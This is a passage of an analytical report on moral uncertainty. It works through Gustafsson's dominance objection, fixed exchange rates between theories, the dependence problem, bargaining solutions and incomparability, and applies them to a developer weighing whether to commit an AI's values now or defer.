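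Gustafsson's case works for any two theories, T1 and T2. Someone has a credence of one half in each. They know that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of the theories, but they don't know which. Reading it will raise their credence in that theory to 1/2 + e, where e is less than 1/4, and lower their credence in the other to 1/2 − e. They will then choose between a safe option and a one-sided option, which is slightly better than the safe one on the theory that the paper supports and much worse on the other.

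| What the paper supports | Option | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | One-sided | 5 | 1 |
| T1 | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| T2 | One-sided | 1 | 5 |
| T2 | Safe | 4 | 4 |

If e is 0.1, the supported theory ends up with a credence of 0.6. Every rule that avoids comparing theories then picks the one-sided option, whichever theory the news supports.

- My Favourite Theory, which follows the theory with the most credence, picks it because 5 is more than 4.
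- My Favourite Option, which picks the option most likely to be right, gives it a 60% chance against 40%.
- The Borda, range and variance rules only compare credences when there are two options, and 0.6 beats 0.4.

The credence that T1 is correct and the paper supports it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing by the credence of 0.5 in T1 gives a 0.6 chance that the paper supports T1 if T1 is correct. The plan is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on T1 and, by symmetry, 3.4 on T2. Always taking the safe option is worth 4 on both. In general, the one-sided plan is worth (1/2 + e) × 5 + (1/2 − e) × 1 = 3 + 4e, which is below 4 whenever e is below 1/4.

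Gustafsson concludes that these rules violate a dominance principle, according to which nobody should follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value on every theory in which they have some credence. The principle needs no common unit, because it compares the two plans separately on T1 and T2. The person does not know which theory is correct, but knows that the safe plan is better on both.

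The result depends on the news being weak. If the paper could raise a credence above 75%, the one-sided plan would be better on both theories. The problem therefore arises for a developer who expects the wait to shift opinion somewhat without settling much.

One argument for My Favourite Theory had been its consistency over time. Gustafsson and Torpman's *In defence of my favourite theory* (2014) argued that the theory's main rivals either are vulnerable to moral versions of money pumps or need a way of comparing theories.

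Oddly, the one-sided option in this case always favors the theory that has just gained support. Gustafsson therefore gives a version in which a coin toss, unconnected with the paper, decides which of two choices comes up. The one-sided option offers 7 on T1 and 1 on T2 in one choice, and 1 on T1 and 7 on T2 in the other. In both, the safe option offers 6 on each theory. The rules now select the one-sided option only when it favors the better-supported theory, and otherwise select the safe option.

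With e = 0.1, T1 gets 7 or 6 with equal chances when the paper supports it, and 6 or 1 when it does not. Its expected value is 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3, against 6 for always playing safe. For any e, the expected value is 5 + 3e, so the rules do worse than playing safe on both theories whenever e is below 1/3. The coin toss keeps credences about options independent of credences in theories, as *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* assumes, so the failure does not come from violating that assumption.

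### Why a fixed exchange rate escapes

Expected choiceworthiness avoids the dominated plan if the exchange rate k stays the same. In the first case, with e = 0.1, the choices are as follows.

| Exchange rate k | If the paper supports T1 | If the paper supports T2 | Plan's value on T1 | Plan's value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | One-sided | Safe | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Between 0.5 and 2 | Safe | Safe | 4 | 4 |
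| Above 2 | Safe | One-sided | 2.8 | 4.6 |

No single rate leads to the one-sided option both times, because k would have to be below 0.5 when the paper supports T1 and above 2 when it supports T2. The range rule produces such a change in k. When the paper supports T1, the gap between the options is 1 point on T1 and 3 on T2, so k is 1/3. When it supports T2, k is 3. The rate differs ninefold between the two cases, even though the person has learned nothing about how the theories compare.

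The protection does not depend on these numbers. A person's credences today are the average of the credences they expect to have later. So someone who picks the best option after each piece of news, always using the same exchange rate between the theories, also picks the plan with the highest total by today's credences. Whatever the exchange rate, that plan cannot be worse than another on both theories.

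Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove a closely related theorem about an AI that serves several people with different beliefs. In their example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. If a robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. They show that if no change to an arrangement would make it better for one person without making it worse for another, the arrangement must give each person a starting weight and then change the weights only according to how well each person's beliefs predicted what the AI observed.

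If theories take the place of people, the theorem describes a developer who updates credences on the evidence and keeps the exchange rate fixed. In Gustafsson's case, the paper makes T1 one and a half times as weighty as T2, but the one-sided option is worth taking only if T1 is more than three times as weighty. Normalizing again triples the ratio to 4.5, and the evidence doesn't justify that increase.

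### Keeping the rules and changing the plan

Defenders of the rules could answer that people should choose a plan at the start and stick to it. With e = 0.1 there are four plans, the three in the table above and the dominated one, which is worth 3.4 on both theories. They resemble the developer's own options, with two that each suit one theory, a compromise, and one that the compromise beats on both. Borda, range and variance all select the safe plan, and My Favourite Theory permits only the plans that T1 or T2 ranks first.

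Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring moral evidence that arrives after the start. The objection is too strong as it stands, because a plan can include a response to each new piece of evidence, as two of the four plans do. But a plan cannot include responses to arguments nobody has thought of, and those are much of what people hope to gain from a long reflection.

One compromise is to normalize over the whole decision tree, including branches that the news has already closed off. This lets people decide afresh and still selects the safe option each time. However, it violates the principle that options out of reach should not matter, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability.

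Suppose two developers each have a credence of 0.6 in T1 and face the same choice between an option that scores 5 and 1 and an option that scores 4 and 4. The first reached this position after a wait in which the news might have gone the other way, and the second has always been in it. If we normalize over the tree, the first should play safe and the second should not, although their options and credences are identical. If the first developer had given their word, a theory that gives weight to promises might distinguish the two cases, but only by changing the scores, which are the same here. This result seems hard to accept to me only if one thinks of the choice as belonging to a single moment. That is Gustafsson's principle, and a defender of planning rejects it.

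The remaining reply, which *Statistical normalization methods* recommends, is to fix the scale by a person's fundamental prior, meaning their earliest credences. The paper's argument for this anticipates Gustafsson's worry. If the scale followed a person's current credences about their options, it could change once they chose. They could then find that they ought to choose one option while knowing that, after choosing it, they would wish they had chosen another. A scale fixed by the fundamental prior never changes, so it never produces a dominated plan.

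Gustafsson rejects setting the scale by a person's earliest credences because it gives up the idea that today's reasons should settle today's choice. Deferring adds another difficulty. The later deciders will usually be different people, and the proposal allows people to differ in their earliest credences. Either the scale changes at the handover, or the later deciders have to adopt the developer's starting credences in place of their own.

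Gustafsson argues that these drawbacks are unavoidable. On his account, people who avoid comparison must follow the slightly more credible theory in a two-way choice like this one. If closed-off options don't matter, they should do the same after the news, whatever it is, which leads to the dominated plan. So any rule that avoids comparison and follows the more credible theory in such a choice must either let closed-off options matter or allow a dominated plan.

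A fixed rate satisfies both principles even if the rate is arbitrary. For that reason, Gustafsson thinks expected choiceworthiness might still be the best approach, although he doubts that anyone can justify one rate over another. His only other suggestion is that rationality might require certainty about morality, which he admits is little help to people who are uncertain. A developer could follow the first suggestion by applying the range rule once, to today's list, and then holding k at 1. The rate would still be as arbitrary as the list, but fixing it would rule out a dominated plan later.

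### When the facts depend on the theory

In these calculations, the paper has a 60% chance of supporting T1 if T1 is correct, although the person's overall credence that it will support T1 is 50%. Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, shows that a rule can go badly wrong when it ignores such differences.

An angel who never lies brings Heloise a box and says that opening it will cause something very good. From the squeal inside, she knows that the box holds either an azzip or a buzzip. She divides her credence equally between two theories of value. On one, releasing an azzip scores 1 and releasing a buzzip scores −2, and on the other the scores are reversed. She should clearly open the box. But she thinks the two creatures are equally likely, so the expected value of opening it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on each theory, and a rule based on these expected values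 implies that she should leave it closed. The figure is the same if a devil brings the box and truthfully promises something very bad.

The calculation goes wrong because the contents of the box depend on which theory is true. If the first theory is true, the angel must have brought an azzip. Podgorski corrects this by calculating an option's value on each theory using the chances that would hold if that theory were true. Opening the angel's present then scores 1 and opening the devil's scores −2. The same correction works for My Favourite Theory and many other rules.

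Podgorski uses the case mainly against philosophers who hold that uncertainty about morality never affects what a person ought to do. Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, replies that these philosophers can still reach the right answer, because Heloise is certain that the angel is honest and so can score opening its present at 1 without asking which creature is inside. That seems a fair defence of their position, but it does not help a developer who is weighing T1 against T2 and has to put numbers in each column.

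Podgorski also describes a wise friend, Ulrikke, who spends her Saturdays on whatever cause she judges worthiest. Because she is wise, where one expects to find her depends on which cause really is worthiest. Anyone who defers in the hope of a better decision expects the later deciders to be something like Ulrikke, so that what they choose depends on which choice really is best.

In the developer's table, the later choice has a 0.70 chance of ending in T1's values if T1 is correct and a 0.05 chance if T2 is. At p = 0.5 the overall chance is 0.375. Using that one figure in both columns would be a mistake, because it leaves out everything that people might learn during the wait. Deferring would score 0.75 on T1 and 5.75 on T2, where the table has 4 and 9. At k = 1 its expected total would be 3.25 instead of the correct 6.5, which would put it below the 5 for either commitment.

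Gustafsson judges plans using chances that depend on which theory is true. Using the overall chances instead would make the one-sided plan worth 3 on each theory, so the rules would look even worse. But the dominance principle would then also rule out expected choiceworthiness at a perfectly good exchange rate, which Gustafsson takes as a reason to keep the chances that depend on the theory. Suppose the news raises the probability of one theory to 3/4, and the choice is between an option worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 2 on that theory and 6 on the other. At k = 1, the first option has the higher total, 4 against 3, whichever theory the news favors. But with overall chances of one half, always choosing the first option would be worth 3 on each theory, and always choosing the second would be worth 4.

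### Choosing the later rule now

The scores of 4 and 9 for deferring rest on the assumption that the later choice ends in one of the two commitments. Suppose the wait also produces a settlement, such as a constitution that reserves most resources for welfare and leaves people in charge of their institutions. The settlement scores 8 on T1 and 9.8 on T2, the losses from delay are still 3 points on T1 and half a point on T2, and p starts at 0.5. Given the chances in the table, news that favours T1 raises credence in T1 to about 0.93, and news that favours T2 raises credence in T2 to 0.76.

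What deferring is worth now depends on how the later deciders choose.

| How the later deciders choose | T1 | T2 | Expected total at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always commit to the favoured theory | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Always adopt the settlement | 5 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| Maximize expected choiceworthiness, with k = 1 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 7.6 |

If the later deciders shortlist only the settlement and the favoured theory's commitment, the range, variance and Borda rules all lead to the first row, which is worse than the second on both theories. Listing all three options fixes this for the range and variance rules in this case, because both then choose as they would at k = 1. It doesn't fix it for the Borda rule, because a compromise between two opposed commitments can at best tie with them under that rule.

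"Defer" is therefore too vague to be a single option on the developer's list. The developer could defer to people who will normalize again or to people bound to a settlement, and this difference can change whether deferring is best. At p = 0.5, guaranteeing the settlement widens the range of k in which deferring is best from 0.67–4 to about 0.54–7.1.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reach a similar view of options in a different way. They picture theories as negotiators who bargain over what a person does, and they discuss a case from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny must make two choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. Her credence is split between a total-welfare theory, which puts much more weight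 on the money, and common-sense morality, which puts much more weight on the killing. If she settles both choices together, the bargain is to let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk. If she takes them one at a time, the theories have nothing to trade, and each choice is decided by a coin toss.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person's options are the plans they are able to decide on now, so Jenny should make both decisions together. That is good advice for making the plan, but it doesn't ensure that she will follow it. Once she has let the two die, she has only the money left to decide, and if she lists her options again she is back to the coin toss. The developer's successors will be in the same position, and they will be less bound by the plan because they never agreed to it.

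The developer therefore has to consider how to bind them, and how tightly. A guaranteed settlement leaves them no discretion. If the news raises their credence in T1 to 93%, they will have to adopt something they think is probably much worse than the alternative, and there will be strong pressure to break the agreement. Critch and Russell see the same weakness in contracts between people with different beliefs, which work only if the parties still honour them after events have shown who was right.

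Fixing the exchange rate and leaving the credences free is a lighter constraint, because the later deciders can still respond fully to new arguments about which theory is correct and lose only the power to reset the scale. But writing a rate into an AI's interim instructions is itself a commitment about values, and the developer would be making it with no more insight into the right k than they have today. If the developer leaves the rate open, they should evaluate deferral by what they expect the later deciders to do with the rate, including the chance that those deciders will normalize again.

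## Deciding about deferral when no comparison is possible

Fixing an exchange rate today and leaving it to later deciders both assume that a rate exists. If the sceptics are right that nothing determines how many points on T1 a point on T2 is worth, the developer must still choose among the same four options. Committing to T1's values (A) scores 10 on T1 and 0 on T2, while committing to T2's values (B) scores 0 on T1 and 10 on T2. Locking in today's law and custom (S) scores 2 on T1 and 1 on T2, and deferring (D) scores 4 on T1 and 9 on T2.

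### Following the most credible theory

Under My Favourite Theory, people should do what the theory they find most credible permits. In the developer's table, it allows only A when p, the credence in T1, is above 0.5, only B when p is below 0.5, and either when p is exactly 0.5. It never allows D, because neither theory ranks D first. My Favourite Option, which picks the option most likely to be right, gives the same results here.

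The usual objection to the rule is that it ignores how much is at stake. Gustafsson answers that saying more is at stake on one theory than on another already assumes an exchange rate between them. He compares theories to national currencies, which have exchange rates without any overarching international currency, but he thinks moral theories lack a non-arbitrary rate. The rule also matches the behavior of many people, who call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly.

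The reply answers complaints about the relative size of the stakes, but the developer can also object that My Favourite Theory would forbid deferring at every credence even if deferring kept 99.9% of the gap between the two commitments on each theory. At p = 0.51, expected choiceworthiness would give the same verdict only if a T2 point were worth less than about a thousandth of a T1 point. The developer can find that a strange assumption to rely on without knowing the true exchange rate between the theories.

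The rule also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the developer has 60% credence in total welfare, divided equally among three versions that disagree about digital minds, and 40% in T2. If the three versions count as separate theories, T2 is the favourite and the developer must choose B, even if all three versions rank A first. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one only if a person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. The developer could probably face such a choice, so the three versions would probably count as separate.

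MacAskill raised a similar case, in which many versions of prioritarianism are together more credible than utilitarianism but each is less credible. Gustafsson replies with a dilemma. If the objection assumes that people should do what is most likely to be right, it relies on My Favourite Option, which leads to cyclic choices. If it assumes that the versions belong together, then theories can be grouped non-arbitrarily, and My Favourite Theory can use that grouping. This is a fair defence in principle, but the developer would have to find the right grouping first, and a mistake would mean choosing B instead of A.

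A variant from Tarsney combines theories into groups wherever their content allows a comparison, then follows the most credible group. It could recommend deferring if the theories within one group disagreed in the right way, as the two views about digital minds sometimes did. But the disagreement between T1 and T2 could not lead it to recommend deferring, because they belong to different groups.

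Gustafsson himself has given up My Favourite Theory, because it can require a plan that is worse on every theory.

### Allowing whatever is best at some rate

If no exchange rate is correct, a developer might adopt a permissive rule that allows any option with the highest expected choiceworthiness for at least one positive rate k. At p = 0.5, A is best when k is below 2/3, D is best when k is between 2/3 and 4, and B is best when k is above 4, so the rule permits all three. It excludes S, which is never best because it scores below D on both theories.

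The rule's weakness is that credences don't affect which options it allows. It lets a developer who is 99.9% sure of T1 commit to T2's values, because B is best at any rate above about 4,000. Even loose limits on k give credences some influence. If the developer can exclude rates below 0.1 and above 10, the rule still allows all three options at p = 0.5, but only A or D at p = 0.9 and only A at p = 0.99. Setting such limits, however, means accepting that theories can be roughly compared, which a thorough sceptic denies.

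The rule is also unsafe when people apply it repeatedly. After either piece of news, it would allow the one-sided option in Gustafsson's example, because a low rate supports that option in one case and a high rate supports it in the other. The developer can avoid this by requiring a single rate to support the whole plan.

Gustafsson suggests that a principle like this may be the closest anyone can get to maximizing expected value without comparing theories. On his stronger version, nobody should follow a plan if another available plan is at least as good on every theory they have credence in and better on one. This version excludes S, and it can also exclude deferring if the alternatives include a lottery between the two commitments.

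### A test that needs no exchange rate

The test in this subsection is this report's own inference, not a result from the literature. It uses the share kept by deferring, which is D's value under a theory when the rival theory's commitment is set to 0 and the theory's own commitment to 1. The shares are d₁ = 0.4 under T1 and d₂ = 0.9 under T2.

With a known exchange rate, deferring is best when w, the weight of T2 relative to T1, meets the condition given earlier:

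(1 − d₁)/d₂ < w < d₁/(1 − d₂)

If no rate is correct, w could be any positive number, and the question is whether any value meets the condition. Some value does exactly when the lower limit is below the upper limit. Multiplying out gives 1 − d₁ − d₂ + d₁d₂ < d₁d₂, which simplifies to d₁ + d₂ > 1.

If both shares are between 0 and 1, deferring is strictly better than both commitments at some exchange rate exactly when the shares add up to more than 1. In the developer's table, they add up to 1.3.

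The threshold is 1 because any lottery between the two theories' values has shares that add up to 1. If the developer commits to T1's values with chance q and to T2's values otherwise, the lottery scores q on T1 and 1 − q on T2. If D's shares add up to more than 1, D is better on both theories than some lottery. For example, deferring scores 0.4 and 0.9, while a lottery with a 25% chance of A scores 0.25 and 0.75.

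If D's shares add up to less than 1, some lottery is better than D on both theories. In the earlier case, where someone might seize the decision during the wait, D's shares were about 0.23 and 0.70. A lottery with a 26% chance of A scores 0.26 and 0.74, so a developer in that position would do better on both theories by drawing lots today than by deferring. This comparison requires no exchange rate or credences because it ranks the two plans on each theory separately, as Gustafsson's principle does.

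Each share was the chance that the later choice ends in that theory's values if the theory is correct, minus the loss from delay. Deferring therefore passes the test only if the two chances add up to more than 1 plus the two losses. In the example, the chances add up to 1.65 (0.70 + 0.95) and the losses add up to 0.35, so deferring passes. With the same losses, it would fail if the chances fell to 0.50 and 0.85, because they would add up to only 1.35. If the later choice is unrelated to the truth, the chances add up to exactly 1, and deferring fails whenever delay causes any loss.

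The same reasoning applies to more than two theories if each assigns 1 to its own commitment and 0 to every rival's. Deferring is then best at some set of rates exactly when the shares of the gap it keeps on each theory add up to more than 1. With five such theories, keeping a little over a fifth on each is enough. This is only a rough guide, because the rivals' commitments will rarely all be equally bad according to a theory.

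Passing the test makes deferring defensible but doesn't make it required. At p = 0.5, a developer who commits to T1's values can still say that A is best at every rate below 2/3, and the test doesn't show that such a rate is wrong. The test also compares D only with A, B and lotteries between them. If the developer could adopt a settlement today that scored 6 on T1 and 9.5 on T2, D would still pass, even though the settlement would beat it on both theories.

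The test also assumes that T2 has a scale. If T2 only ranks options, d₂ has no meaning, and the developer can say only that each theory places D between the two commitments.

### Bargaining between theories

Another way to reach a single answer is to imagine that each theory has a representative, and to ask what the representatives would agree on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, worked this out with a standard solution from the mathematician John Nash. The method starts from a fallback, which stands for what each representative would get without an agreement. Writing u₁ and u₂ for an option's scores and f₁ and f₂ for the fallback's, it picks the option with the largest product

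N(X) = [u₁(X) − f₁]ᵖ × [u₂(X) − f₂]¹⁻ᵖ

among the options that leave neither theory below its fallback. Multiplying every T2 score by ten multiplies every product by the same number, so the choice does not change and the method needs no exchange rate. It does need each theory to have an interval scale.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt allow lotteries between options. In one of their examples, one option scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 0.7 on both. With a fallback of 0 on each theory, the third option wins outright for credences between 0.3 and 0.7. By the same calculation, D wins outright in the developer's table when p is between 0.10 and 0.40. These limits are 1 − d₂ and d₁, so under this fallback an option that fails the two-share test cannot win outright.

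Outside those limits the method recommends a lottery. At p = 0.5, the developer would defer with probability 5/6 and otherwise commit to T1's values. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this feature doubtful. They imagine James, who wants to divide a charity budget between fighting poverty and helping animals because he is unsure which matters more. Nash's method supports dividing the money, but it rates a weighted coin toss that sends all of it to one cause as equally good, and few people who want to split their donations would agree. An irreversible lottery over humanity's values seems worse still.

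Excluding lotteries does not solve the problem. With a fallback of 0 on each theory, A gives T2's representative no gain, so A's product is zero. D then wins as long as the developer has any credence in T2, even if they are 99.99% sure of T1.

The choice of fallback matters even more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several, including the worst available score on each theory, a lottery that picks each theory's favourite option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory, and doing nothing. Since the theories are not really negotiating, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what would happen if negotiation failed. The table applies the method to the four options with six fallbacks. One fallback is the earlier option X, which releases the AI with no value target and scores 1 on T1 and −90 on T2.

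| Fallback | Choice without lotteries | With lotteries, D wins outright for p between |
|---|---|---|
| Worst score on each theory (0 and 0) | D at every credence | 0.10 and 0.40 |
| S | D at every credence | 0.06 and 0.27 |
| Lottery weighted by credence | D for p between 0.10 and 0.40, otherwise no agreement | 0.23 and 0.33 |
| A | A | never |
| D | D | any credence |
| X | D for p below 0.08, otherwise A | 0.01 and 0.04 |

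If the fallback is S, D is the only option that is better on both theories, since A is worse than S on T2 and B is worse than S on T1. If the fallback is A, no option is better on T1, so A stands. A developer who thinks indecision would leave current arrangements locked in should therefore defer, while one who thinks the AI will pursue total welfare unless somebody agrees to stop it should let it do so. Indecision might also leave the AI with its limited target, in which case the fallback is D and no agreement can replace it.

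The last row has an awkward result. Releasing an AI with no target is far worse on T2 than on T1, relative to the other options, so T2's representative has more reason to accept a bad deal and the bargain favours T1. Bargaining between people who can walk away does work this way, but it is hard to see why the danger of a disaster on T2 should give T2 less influence.

Kaczmarek and colleagues chose a different fallback, developing an approach that Plant (2022) had described less formally in *Wheeling and dealing*. Each representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in its theory. Someone torn between a deworming charity and local soup kitchens would then divide their donations in proportion to their credences, unless both representatives could gain from a trade.

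When a choice can't be divided, each representative holds a lottery ticket instead. In the paper's example, a flooding mine has 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. On one theory all the animals count equally, and on the other a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. Blocking the giraffes' shaft scores 10 on both theories, blocking the canaries' shaft scores 20 on the first and 5 on the second, and blocking neither scores 16 and 8. With equal credence in the two theories, a lottery between their preferred options has an expected score of 15 on the first and 7.5 on the second. Both representatives therefore do better by agreeing in advance that the winner will block neither shaft.

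Deferring resembles leaving both shafts open. If a contract must name a single act that the developer will carry out whoever wins the lottery, both representatives can gain only by agreeing to defer, and only when p, the credence in T1, is between 0.10 and 0.40. Where no contract settles the matter, under one version of the theory the developer should choose the act most likely to win the lottery. The developer would then defer at p = 0.39 but commit to T2's values at p = 0.45, so a higher credence in T1 would lead to the worst option according to T1.

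Letting the contracts include lotteries removes this reversal. Deferring is then the most likely act for p between about 0.08 and 0.64. But this means using random draws that nobody will carry out to find the most likely result, and Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about randomizing. In a case about pushing a man in front of a trolley, one of them finds it plausible to let a lottery decide, while another finds it "wildly unattractive".

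Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the version they published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they call bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. The main drawback for the developer is that the result now depends on the fallback instead of the exchange rate. A developer who can't justify a value of k will find it no easier to justify one fallback over another.

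### Replacing the theories

Some philosophers try to avoid comparing theories by changing what the uncertainty is about. Jennifer Rose Carr proposed that people divide their credence among hypotheses about how valuable their options are, instead of among theories. Each hypothesis lists a value for each option, and one hypothesis matches the correct morality, whatever that is. People can then maximize expected value as they would under ordinary uncertainty.

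In the developer's case, one hypothesis might give A, B, S and D the values 10, 0, 2 and 4, and another might give them 0, 10, 1 and 9. A third might give them 0, 100, 10 and 90, which describes the same priorities as the second with ten times as much at stake. Deferring is best if the developer has equal credence in the first two hypotheses, but committing to T2's values is best if it has equal credence in the first and third. Carr's method requires the developer to divide credence between the second and third hypotheses, and a developer with no evidence about k has no evidence about how to divide it.

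Aboodi accepts that Carr's calculation works once all the hypotheses share a unit, but asks how anyone could justify arriving at such hypotheses. Inti, who was torn over eating fish, could justify hers because she built both herself in one unit. Aboodi adds that her reasoning would be just as good if she called each hypothesis a theory, which suggests that avoiding theories does not improve it.

Makins proposes comparing a person's desires on the supposition that each theory is true. This prevents theories with enormous stakes from dominating the decision, because those desires need not grow in proportion to a theory's stakes. Makins's account of rationality does not require any particular degree of commitment to morality.

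One objection comes from motivational internalism, the view that judging an act right necessarily gives a person some motivation to do it. Makins replies that a weak version causes no trouble, since other motives can outweigh the moral one. On a strong version, moral judgments always override other motives, and swamping returns. Makins thinks people who hold the strong version have little reason to complain, because they already believe a high-stakes moral judgment should determine what one does.

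A harder case for the method is a developer who wants only to do what is right. Makins allows for such people, whose desires match the theories' scores as closely as possible. To use the method, this developer must ask whether they want to defer if T2 is true more strongly than they want to commit if T1 is true. The answer is a fact about the developer's mind, so Makins is right that the comparison has meaning. But the developer wanted the relative strength of these desires to match that of the reasons, and if the reasons can't be compared, they have no relative strength to match. At p = 0.5, a developer whose desires correspond to k = 1 would defer and one whose desires correspond to k = 5 would commit to T2's values, and Makins would count both as rational.

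### Incomparable values within one theory

Incomparability can also occur within a single theory. MacAskill and colleagues note that if a theory treats some values as incomparable, it ranks only some pairs of options, so no set of scores can represent it. In a chapter of his thesis, MacAskill discusses what he calls infectious incomparability, where even a small credence in such a theory may make it impossible to rank options overall, although the other theories rank them clearly.

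Suppose, to isolate the problem, that T1 and T2 share a unit and k is 1. The developer has 49.5% credence in each and 1% in T3, on which welfare and self-government both matter but no amount of one can be weighed against any amount of the other. On T1 and T2 together, deferring scores about 1.5 points higher than each commitment. T3 adds 1% of the gap between the options on T3, but that gap has no size, and it is not even clear which option it favours. Strictly, the overall difference therefore has no value. The same argument would apply if the credence in T3 were one in a million, and few people could rule out every theory of this kind.

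Whether the infection spreads depends on how far the incomparability extends. Many people who say they can't compare a friendship with a career would still say that a close friendship matters more than a trivial promotion. If T3 is like this, it leaves the gap between two options unsettled only within limits. At 1% credence in T3, the verdict for deferring could change only if the gap on T3 could exceed about 149 points, almost fifteen times the distance between A and B on T1. If the gap could be up to 10 points in either direction, the verdict could change only if credence in T3 were at least about 13%.

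If there are no limits, more of the ranking is lost, but not all of it. Deferring brings more welfare and more self-government than locking in today's law and custom, so T3 ranks D above S, and D stays above S overall. A, B and D become unranked against each other, which leaves the developer with the same three options as the permissive rule. All four would be unranked only given a theory on which each has some incomparable value, such as one on which preserving inherited ways of life has a worth that nothing else can be measured against. With even slight credence in that theory, the developer could no longer say that deferring is better than S.

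Several of the rules for deciding without comparisons avoid the problem but have drawbacks. My Favourite Theory ignores T3 unless T3 is the favourite. Makins can allow a person to have definite desires on the supposition that T3 is true, and makes this point about theories with circular rankings. The Borda rule treats options that T3 leaves unranked as ties, so T3 would give D a score of 1, S a score of −1, and the two commitments 0. This keeps T3's influence small, but incomparable options differ from tied ones. An improvement can break a tie, whereas a slightly better version of A would still be incomparable with D.

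Bargaining, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set it up, can't include T3 because it requires every theory to obey the axioms of expected utility, and so to rank any two options. They concede that they don't know how to drop this requirement, even though people may have some credence in theories that violate it.

### Waiting until the problem is solved

Since every rule has a serious drawback, a developer might suggest deferring until philosophers work out how to compare theories. This seems modest, but the developer needs some reason to think waiting is worth the loss it causes, and that loss is much larger according to T1 than according to T2.

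If comparison is impossible, there is no exchange rate to learn by waiting. People might still settle on a rate and act on it, but whatever led them to it would presumably have nothing to do with whether T1 or T2 is correct. Deferring therefore fails the two-share test. On each theory, some lottery held today would be better than waiting.

If comparison is possible but the rate k is unknown, learning k can be valuable. For example, suppose the earlier developer with p = 0.5 thinks k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. Learning k would let this developer commit to T1's values if k is 0.1 and to T2's values if k is 10. With T1's unit fixed, the expected total rises from 25.25 to 27.5, a gain of 2.25 T1 points. With T2's unit fixed, the gain is 2.25 T2 points.

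Using the delay figures in the developer's table, waiting would lose about 2.8 points in the first calculation and 7.8 in the second, so it would not be worthwhile for this purpose alone, though getting a quick answer might be. But to do this calculation, the developer must assign credences to exchange rates and choose which unit to hold fixed, which assumes much of what the wait was supposed to provide.

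A short pause to study the problem is only slightly easier to defend. Suppose a month's work loses a thousandth of the gap on each theory and gives a 55% chance of making the commitment favored by whichever theory is correct. The shares are 0.549 each, so the pause passes the test. But it is the best option only if the weight of T2 relative to T1 is between about 0.82 and 1.22, whereas the deferral in the table is best between 0.67 and 4. The range is narrow because the later choice is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, even though waiting loses almost nothing.

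MacAskill and colleagues say at the start of their book that nobody will resolve these moral questions soon and that people still have to act. A developer can still justify deferring, without an exchange rate between the theories, if waiting is likely to reveal which theory is correct or to produce a settlement that is better under both.
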